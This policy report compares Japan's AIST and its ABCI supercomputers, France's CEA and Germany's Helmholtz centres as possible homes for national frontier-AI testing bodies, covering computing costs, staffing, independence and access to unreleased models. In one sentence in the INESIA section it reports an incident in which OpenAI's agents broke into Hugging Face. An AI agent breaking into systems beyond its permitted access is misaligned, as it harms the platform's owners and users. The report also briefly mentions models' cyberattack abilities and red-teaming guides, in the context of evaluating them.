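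In the year to March 2026, the National Institute of Informatics used ABCI to build LLM-jp-4, a family of open language models. According to the institute's summary for ABCI, it trained them on 11.74 trillion tokens (pieces of words). The smaller of the two main versions has 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model).

A common rule of thumb puts the operations needed for training at six times the parameters times the tokens:

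6 × 8 billion × 11.74 trillion ≈ 5.6 × 10²³

Training runs rarely reach more than about 40% of a machine's peak speed. At that rate, all of ABCI 3.0 would do about 2.5 × 10¹⁸ operations a second and finish the run in 2.6 days, but no single user normally gets the whole machine. On 32 reserved nodes, the run would take about nine weeks and cost roughly ¥120 million at the discounted rate.

ABCI 1.0 could not have done this so easily. Fujitsu (2025) calculated that all of ABCI 1.0's GPUs together could perform 2.2 × 10²² operations in the 24 hours allowed for a special "grand challenge" run. Training the same model would have taken 25 such runs. Fujitsu used this calculation to explain why it had trained a language model on Fugaku, Japan's general-purpose supercomputer.

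The largest AI companies use far more computing power than AIST. A training run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations, in line with outside estimates for the largest runs of 2025, would take ABCI 3.0 more than six years with no other users. AIST's data centre has a power supply of 6 megawatts. In October 2025, Anthropic announced that a deal with Google would bring it more than a gigawatt of computing capacity in 2026, over 160 times as much from one supplier.

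Japan therefore cannot use ABCI to train a model that competes with the best, but could use it to test one. A single node has enough memory to run a model with several hundred billion parameters, and ABCI has 766 nodes. To run a frontier model there, a tester would first have to persuade its developer to put the weights on a shared public machine.

The models Japanese teams trained on ABCI are good for their size. On a Japanese conversation test, the two LLM-jp-4 versions scored 7.54 and 7.82, against 7.29 for OpenAI's GPT-4o. But GPT-4o dates from 2024, and OpenAI has released far stronger models since. NICT's *世界最大級の高品質な日本語データを用いた日本文化、アイデンティティーに忠実なLLMの構築* describes a much larger Japanese model, with 208 billion parameters, which NICT also trained from scratch.

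AIST and the Institute of Science Tokyo build their Swallow models more cheaply, by taking another developer's open model and continuing its training, mostly on Japanese text. For the latest versions, Institute of Science Tokyo's *最先端AIモデルの研究開発* names OpenAI's GPT-OSS and the Chinese model Qwen3 as starting points. The continued training of GPT-OSS used 400 billion tokens, about 3% of the number used to train LLM-jp-4. The Swallow models only partly meet the Japanese government's aim of "sovereign" AI that does not depend on foreign technology. Every model trained on ABCI also depends on American chips.

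### Paying for the next machine

Each generation of ABCI needed a separate political decision, because AIST did not pay for any of them out of its operating grant. The first was funded through a 2016 supplementary budget for AI research sites at Kashiwa and on Tokyo's waterfront. The same budget also paid for robot and sensor laboratories. Under the plan published by the Cabinet Office, the computer had to reach at least 0.13 exaflops. AIST got four times that, presumably because chips improved faster than the planners had assumed.

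In December 2019 the industry ministry reported that ABCI had more than 1,000 users, mostly from companies, and that they had to wait too long. It budgeted ¥2.0 billion for a second purchase to double the machine's capacity, and the extension opened in May 2021. The ministry paid for ABCI 3.0 from its economic security fund.

AIST could hardly have saved enough to buy ABCI 3.0 itself. If the machine lasts five years, its purchase cost comes to ¥7.2 billion a year, about 5% of AIST's spending, and the state expects efficiency cuts to shrink the operating grant slightly.

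At the discounted price, user fees could roughly cover the chips and the power, with almost nothing left for staff, repairs or the building. If users keep the nodes busy 80% of the time, they use about 5.4 million node-hours a year. The purchase then costs about ¥1,340 per node-hour, and electricity adds perhaps ¥135, assuming ¥20 per kilowatt-hour. The discounted price is ¥1,650, or ¥1,500 before the 10% sales tax. If the machine has to be replaced after four years, the purchase alone costs about ¥1,680 per node-hour, and the fees fall short. Reservations bring in more, but many users pay with public research money, so the fees would still come largely from the state.

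The useful life of such a machine may be closer to four years. By early 2026, a year after ABCI 3.0 opened, RIKEN was taking delivery of a supercomputer with 1,600 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell GPUs (山本 2026, *スーパーコンピュータ 「理究（RIKYU）」／「ROQUO」について*). Each of these GPUs is more than twice as fast for AI as one of AIST's. ABCI 1.0 ran for six years, and by the end its users were competing for the 960 newer GPUs. ABCI warned of congestion on them in September 2023 and again in July 2024.

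Replacing the supercomputer also interrupted service. AIST closed the old machine at the end of October 2024 and offered no computing in November or December (ABCI, 2024). In its release notes that December, the Swallow team mentioned the closure as a constraint (*Swallow LLM*). The Institute of Science Tokyo trained another Swallow model, with 70 billion parameters, on Amazon's cloud (Fujii, *Training Llama 3.3 Swallow*). A body that had to test new AI models all year would need a second machine or a commercial contract to cover such gaps.

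The state can also rent computing instead of buying it. In February 2024 the industry ministry offered ¥8.4 billion towards seven organisations' use of cloud computers, including one of Google's, according to Jiji Press' *国産生成AI、開発支援に84億円 企業・大学のスパコン利用補助* (2024). Renting is quicker and gives access to newer chips, but the state has no computer left to use when the subsidy ends. Renting is probably better for a single large training run, while owning seems to make more sense for work that continues every year or uses data the state wants to keep in its own building.

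### Quality guidelines and safety research

AIST's best-known work on AI quality, the *Machine Learning Quality Management Guideline*, needed little computing. AIST's AI and cybersecurity researchers published it in 2020, and the institute has revised it several times since. A company that follows the guideline first chooses from graded levels of safety, accuracy and fairness for its system, then translates them into properties that developers can check. For a camera that detects pedestrians, developers would list the conditions it will meet, such as rain and darkness, and check that the training data covers each combination that matters. They would also check that small changes to an image do not change the system's output.

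This is close to what DLR's institute does for aircraft, and it is just as hard to apply to a general-purpose model. AIST added a guideline for generative AI in 2025. AIST staff also take part in the international committee that writes AI standards, and they wanted the 2020 guideline to contribute to its work. Committee members negotiate over every text, so it is hard to tell how much of a finished standard comes from AIST. A guideline that companies already use should at least give AIST a stronger position in those negotiations.

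AIST's experience with language models comes mostly from building them. The Swallow project has its own evaluation framework, which measures useful abilities rather than dangerous ones. The Institute of Science Tokyo's team recently rebuilt it for models that reason at length before they answer.

Outside teams have also used ABCI for safety work. In a government-funded project led by the cloud company Sakura Internet, researchers used ABCI to train medical language models that hospitals could run without sending patient data outside. According to the project's summary, the team then tried the system on real hospital data for tasks such as drafting documents, which served as a safety check for one defined use.

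### Skills, users and influence

The clearest gain for the state is in skills. When AIST planned the first ABCI, it relied partly on outsiders. Matsuoka Satoshi, a supercomputer expert from the Tokyo Institute of Technology, headed the joint laboratory that AIST and the university opened in February 2017, with AIST's Ogawa Hirotaka as his deputy. In its slides, AIST described the university's strength as building hardware and its own as software for large datasets. Ogawa, Takano and Takizawa all published on the earlier ABCI machines and then wrote the paper on ABCI 3.0 together. Few governments have a team like AIST's, which has bought, installed and run three generations of AI computers and could probably tell a minister whether a supplier's offer was reasonable.

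Only a handful of people have that knowledge. Some of it is now at AIST Solutions, where Ogawa works, so a minister would have to go through one more organisation to get it.

ABCI has had about 3,000 users since 2018. In its first year, Sony and Fujitsu used it to set world speed records for training image-recognition systems. Most users in 2019 were companies, but by 2025 most of the unexpected demand came from the public sector. Takano and colleagues wanted such a change, arguing that ABCI should concentrate on national needs and start-ups because Japanese cloud companies had grown and could serve ordinary customers. Sales closed early in two successive years, which suggests that ABCI cannot fully meet even this narrower demand.

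Owning ABCI gives Japan influence over the people who need it, because AIST can favour some kinds of research and require users to publish their results. AIST has no such influence over OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which have far more computing power and no reason to use ABCI. In 2024 the government set up an AI safety institute in another agency of the industry ministry, although AIST had the supercomputer and the quality guideline.

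## Would this kind of establishment suit a national body for frontier AI?

France, Germany and Japan all have large research establishments with AI researchers and powerful computers, but none of them has put such an establishment in charge of testing frontier AI models. That may have been a mistake, but anyone who recommends copying CEA, Helmholtz or AIST has to explain why their own countries did not give them this job.

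### Who tests frontier models now

France's national institute for AI evaluation and security, INESIA, began in January 2025. According to ANSSI's *Retour sur la journée scientifique de l'INESIA*, it has four members: the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the computer science institute Inria, the national metrology laboratory LNE, and PEReN, a government team of experts on digital regulation. The prime minister's secretariat for defence and national security (SGDSN) and the economy ministry's directorate for business (DGE) steer it.

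CEA is not a member of INESIA, but LNE is, and it is an EPIC like CEA. When INESIA opened, LNE had worked on measuring AI for more than 15 years and had carried out more than 1,500 evaluations (LNE, 2025). France has therefore brought an establishment of this kind into its AI testing, though LNE is much smaller than CEA. CEA follows the subject from outside INESIA. In CEA's *Les grands modèles de langage sont-ils (aussi) des hackeurs ?* (2026), the head of AI at its List institute explains the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

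French AI schemes tend to start slowly. The Cour des comptes found in *La stratégie nationale pour l’intelligence artificielle* (2025) that by 30 June 2025 the state had spent only 35% of the money planned for 2023–2025. INESIA's share was €36 million, and the state had not yet committed any of it. The Cour also notes that the government created no new legal entity for INESIA, which therefore cannot employ anyone or sign a contract in its own name.

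Japan opened its AI Safety Institute in February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), which works on cybersecurity and digital skills for the industry ministry. IPA is an incorporated administrative agency like AIST, so Japan has come closest to the establishment's legal form, but IPA is not mainly a research body. AIST is one of the institute's several partner organisations.

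Germany's AISI Deutschland currently consists of staff from the cybersecurity authority BSI and the Federal Network Agency. Germany has not decided on the institute's permanent legal form and could still choose something like a Helmholtz centre.

The usual comparison is with Britain's AI Security Institute. It grew out of a taskforce that the government announced in April 2023, became the AI Safety Institute that November, and took its present name in February 2025.

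| | Legal status | Staff | Money | Part played by the large establishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France: INESIA | No legal personality | Members' own staff | €36 million planned | CEA is not a member |
| Japan: AI Safety Institute | Part of IPA, a separate agency | A few dozen in its first two years | Through IPA | AIST is a partner |
| Germany: AISI Deutschland | Permanent form undecided | From two federal authorities | Through the authorities for now | No Helmholtz centre in the first phase |
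| Britain: AI Security Institute | Unit of the science and technology department | More than 100 technical staff (2025) | About £100 million a year, as announced in 2023 | – |

None of the three governments appears to have explained why it passed over its large research establishment. The most likely reason is that another body already did similar work. In all three countries a cybersecurity body got a leading role, which suggests that ministers saw frontier AI primarily as a security problem.

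### The argument for an establishment

The argument has six premises:

1. The state needs lasting judgement of its own on frontier models.
2. A ministry unit cannot hire or keep the people for this.
3. A separate establishment can.
4. An establishment can deliver findings that ministers and companies dislike.
5. It can keep secrets and still publish.
6. It can pay for the computing.

The last three support an establishment only if it does these things better than a ministry unit would.

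The French think tank Institut Montaigne made a similar proposal in *Pour une Autorité française de l'IA* (2024), almost three years before INESIA published its first results. It recommended immediately setting up an evaluation centre, probably inside LNE, with 40 to 50 evaluators and at least ten people to help companies follow EU rules. Researchers from Inria, CNRS and CEA's List institute would support the centre, and Parliament would later turn it into an independent authority. At CEA's average labour cost of roughly €100,000 a person, the staff would cost €5 million to €6 million a year.

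Others, including Kevin Baum, doubt that a new body is the right solution. Baum prefers a "roof" over Germany's existing expertise. The Cour des comptes found the governance of French AI policy too complex and recommended a general secretariat to coordinate the ministries. Its advice concerns AI policy as a whole, but a new establishment would be one more body to coordinate.

### Does each state need its own judgement?

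The need for a national body is clearest for questions specific to one country. British and American institutes have little reason to do France's work on such questions. Inria, for example, has built a ranking of how well language models handle French language and culture, and INESIA measures how models respond to narratives in public debate.

The need for national testing is less obvious for general abilities such as hacking, because a model has much the same abilities in every country. Institut Montaigne expected a French centre to receive information from other countries' institutes about their tests. A small state could save a lot of money by relying on such results.

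An ally can stop sharing its findings, and a ministry with no experts cannot tell whether someone else's test was any good. A state therefore seems to need its own experts, but this is as much a reason for a small permanent team as for a large establishment. Research grants alone would not provide a permanent team. Inria has started a €13.5 million research programme on evaluating AI, according to LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l’IA* (2026), but a programme with a fixed sum does not guarantee anyone a job afterwards.

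### Can a ministry unit hire and keep the people?

The British institute is strong evidence that a ministry unit can hire technical staff. It has no legal personality of its own, yet it recruited more than 100 of them within about two years, using a special pay allowance.

Its work also appears to matter to developers. CeSIA's *Seuls 8 % des Français veulent accélérer l'IA*, a newsletter from a French AI safety organisation, reports that the institute rated OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber the most powerful model for cyberattacks it had tested. OpenAI then limited access to accredited defenders. The test may not have caused the restriction, but OpenAI evidently let the institute examine a very sensitive model.

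A supporter of the establishment model could answer that Britain is a special case. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so many of the right people already lived nearby, and the government provided unusually large funds. According to the Sénat, France's 2026 budget gave the whole of SGDSN only 18 new posts, while three other bodies in the same budget programme lost 25 between them. Institut Montaigne's plan calls for 40 to 50 evaluators, more than twice the number of posts SGDSN gained. However, a public establishment can face the same limit, since CEA also has a staff ceiling.

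It is less clear whether a ministry unit can keep its staff. The British institute survived a change of government in July 2024, but in February 2025 ministers renamed it and moved its focus towards security and away from subjects such as bias, without needing a vote in Parliament. They could change the pay allowance just as easily. Someone who gives up a private salary for a public career has reason to worry about such changes, and the institute is too young to show how many will stay for ten years.

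The premise is therefore wrong about hiring staff, though it may be right about keeping them. A law that fixed the institute's purpose and pay rules would make it easier to keep them without moving anyone out of the ministry.

### Would an establishment hire better?

On present evidence, this kind of establishment would not suit a national body for frontier AI unless it were also exempt from pay controls. Ministries hold down pay at CEA, the federal pay scale binds the Helmholtz centres, and AIST, which has more freedom over pay, seems to use it cautiously.

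None of the three countries has tried an establishment with a publicly funded allowance for AI specialists, so there is no direct evidence on whether one would do better than the British unit. Such an establishment might keep people longer, since CEA's staff rarely resign and can move between subjects without leaving. This advantage would be small for people who care only about AI and could work for any developer.

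### Findings that ministers or companies dislike

The think tank Institut Montaigne had a good reason for preferring an independent authority to an agency attached to the government, such as ANSSI. A government that wants its country to lead in AI may play down the risks and spend less on evaluating them, particularly if it becomes hard to build stronger models without greater danger.

INESIA, France's national institute for AI evaluation and security, counts the national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, among its members. The economy ministry's enterprise directorate, DGE, helps to steer INESIA and also promotes French industry, so a damaging report on a French company's model would put DGE in an awkward position.

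But this is an argument for an independent authority, which is different from an establishment like CEA. French law forbids anyone to give instructions to the members of an independent authority, and many such authorities have no legal personality. CEA has legal personality, but the government appoints its head and two thirds of its board.

Institut Montaigne's plan also has conflicts. Its centre would test frontier models while also helping French AI companies follow EU rules and cover their costs, which would give them an advantage over large foreign companies. Staff who help a company may find it hard to publish a bad result about its model. The later authority would also regulate general-purpose models, so developers might tell it less. There is already the same worry about the Federal Network Agency's part in the German institute.

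There is little evidence from practice. The British result on GPT-5.5-Cyber was public, but a finding that a model is exceptionally powerful may flatter its developer. Publishing a report that a company's safeguards do not work, or that a project favoured by a minister is unsafe, would be a harder test. A fixed term for the institute's head and a legal duty to publish results after a set delay would probably help more than legal personality, and Parliament could require both for any kind of body.

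### Keeping secrets and publishing

One establishment can do both secret and open work, as CEA does by keeping its warhead work at separate sites. This is no reason to prefer an establishment, however, because government agencies do both as well. ANSSI protects the state's networks, and in December 2026 it published a technical report with Inria and PEReN on evaluating AI in cybersecurity. Legal separation does not protect secrets by itself, as AIST's data leak showed.

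A large establishment could be more useful here as a partner. INESIA works on nuclear, radiological, biological, chemical and explosive risks, but ANSSI's description of that work mentions only biology and chemistry. Few people outside CEA's military directorate could judge whether a model's answer revealed something important about nuclear weapons. CEA could check such answers for INESIA without running the institute or publishing the questions.

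### Paying for computing

Establishments rarely buy the largest computers from their ordinary budgets. AIST needed special government money for each generation of ABCI. France likewise more than tripled the capacity of Jean Zay, a public supercomputer for research, mainly with €40 million from its AI strategy. Demand is still more than five times its capacity, according to the Cour des comptes. In September 2025 France also opened Asgard, a classified computer that cost €600 million, but only the armed forces may use it.

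If a developer gives testers only a week with a model before release, they cannot wait in a long queue for computing time. They need reserved time, and a government can reserve it for a ministry unit as easily as for an establishment. Testers need less computing when they use a model through the developer's interface, because the model then runs on the developer's machines. An establishment has a clearer advantage when the testers hold the model's weights, because it already has engineers who can run the model on a secure computer, while a new ministry unit would have to find them.

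### Extra pay from the companies under test

Germany's exemption from the ban on better treatment lets institutes pay scientists above the federal pay scale, but mainly with private money. In its 2026 bill, the federal government presents this as a way to compete for staff without additional public funds. The rule is reasonable for battery research but bad for a body that judges AI developers, because those developers are the companies most likely to pay for its research.

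Suppose that 20 testers each earn €90,000 a year from public money and another €60,000 from contracts with one developer, or €1.2 million a year in contract pay for the group. If the developer ends the contracts after a critical report, each tester loses 40% of their salary. The developer would not have to threaten anyone, because the testers would already know this.

There are several possible ways round the problem:

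- The institute could spread the cost over many companies. With ten equal clients, losing one would cost each tester only €6,000. But there are few frontier developers, and they have a common interest in lenient tests.
- It could publish who pays. The bill notes that the institutes it newly covers must be open about how they use their project grants, but this would not tell the reader of a test report who had paid the testers.
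- It could take money from a foundation. The foundation might own shares in AI companies, or have strong views on what the tests should find.
- The state could make all developers pay a levy, whatever their results. France already uses a tax on nuclear installations to help pay for a research reactor. In Germany, however, income from a levy would be public money, so the exemption would not allow the institute to spend it on higher salaries.

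Of these options, the levy is the best for independence, but the German exemption rules it out. An institute could avoid this restriction through an individual exception or a collective agreement, in which case it would not need the exemption.

Charging for tests creates a milder form of the same problem. Institut Montaigne suggested that income from evaluation services could eventually cover part of the centre's costs, as it does at LNE. A company that can choose its tester may choose the most lenient one. The state can remove most of this danger by assigning the tester and fixing the fee in advance.

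This objection rules out the German exemption as a model for an AI testing body. The body could still be an establishment, because €1.2 million is a small sum for a state and Britain pays its allowance from public funds.

### Founding takes years and models change in months

A national body for frontier AI that planned its staff and tests in 2024 and opened in 2026 could have started with tests that every new model passed. DLR's AI institute took almost two years to open, even though DLR already existed. In early 2024, Institut Montaigne cited practice machines on a hacking training site as evidence of what the best models could break into. CeSIA's newsletter reports that by 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had found 271 previously unknown vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser, in a collaboration with Mozilla, which makes Firefox.

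Avoiding a new legal entity does not guarantee speed, though. INESIA published its first results on 7 December 2026, according to Boursorama's *La France avance ses pions dans la sécurité de l'IA* (2026), more than 22 months after it began. The British taskforce and its successor took about 13 months from announcement to published test results, in May 2024. Japan's institute published guides to safety evaluation and to red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, within about seven months. A guide is quicker to produce than a set of tests, so this comparison somewhat overstates the Japanese institute's speed.

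INESIA's lack of legal personality may have slowed it down. The Cour des comptes lists seven schemes for embedded, energy-saving and trustworthy AI, and INESIA was the only one with no money committed by June 2025. It was also the newest, but the state still had to choose an existing body to handle its money, whereas an institute with its own accounts could have received a grant directly. Involving an establishment does not make French funding immediate, however. DeepGreen, a comparable scheme for a software platform that CEA helps to steer, had its first money committed about seven months after its announcement in April 2023.

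The usual answer is to start inside an existing body and settle the permanent form later, as Institut Montaigne proposed and Germany is doing. This deals with most of the objection, but temporary arrangements tend to last. INESIA's published plans for 2027 cover better methods, skills in attacking models, incidents, and closer cooperation at home and abroad, but do not mention giving INESIA its own legal form.

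Speed also matters after an establishment opens. Hcéres advised CEA to become more agile and to keep some room for unforeseen challenges, which suggests that long-established bodies can be slow too. Helmholtz programmes last seven years. An AI body would need money and posts that its director could move within weeks, and CEA and the Helmholtz centres have few such resources.

### Access to unreleased models

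A developer can refuse to show its model even to the best testers, and none of the four institutes appears to have a legal right to see a model before release. According to Institut Montaigne, France joined an agreement at the 2023 AI Safety Summit that allowed some governments to test the largest companies' models before they went on sale. The agreement was voluntary, so each test needed the company's consent.

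Legal form matters little here, as the release of Anthropic's Mythos shows. A unit inside a British ministry took part in the release, while Germany, despite its public research establishments, at first had no access.

Companies have their own reasons to agree to testing. Skilled testers may find a weakness that the company missed, and a government may know things about hostile states that no company does. A body's legal form affects these reasons only indirectly, through whom it can hire and whether it also acts as a regulator. Because of its legal form, INESIA also cannot sign a confidentiality agreement itself, so the state or one of INESIA's members has to sign instead.

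EU law helps much more once a model is on the market, because the AI Act largely exempts research and testing before then. The Act lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, request access to them and appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluations. A national institute's staff could serve as such experts, and ANSSI says that INESIA's work already supports the Act's application. The experts must be independent of AI providers, so a team whose salaries come partly from developers might not qualify.

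A national law could make early access a condition of selling a model in the country. Developers might then release their models there later, or not at all, and an EU member state would have to reconcile the law with the AI Act. The United States could impose the condition most easily, because several of the leading developers are based there. France, Germany and Japan would probably do better to negotiate access together, since a developer can ignore one of them more easily than all three.
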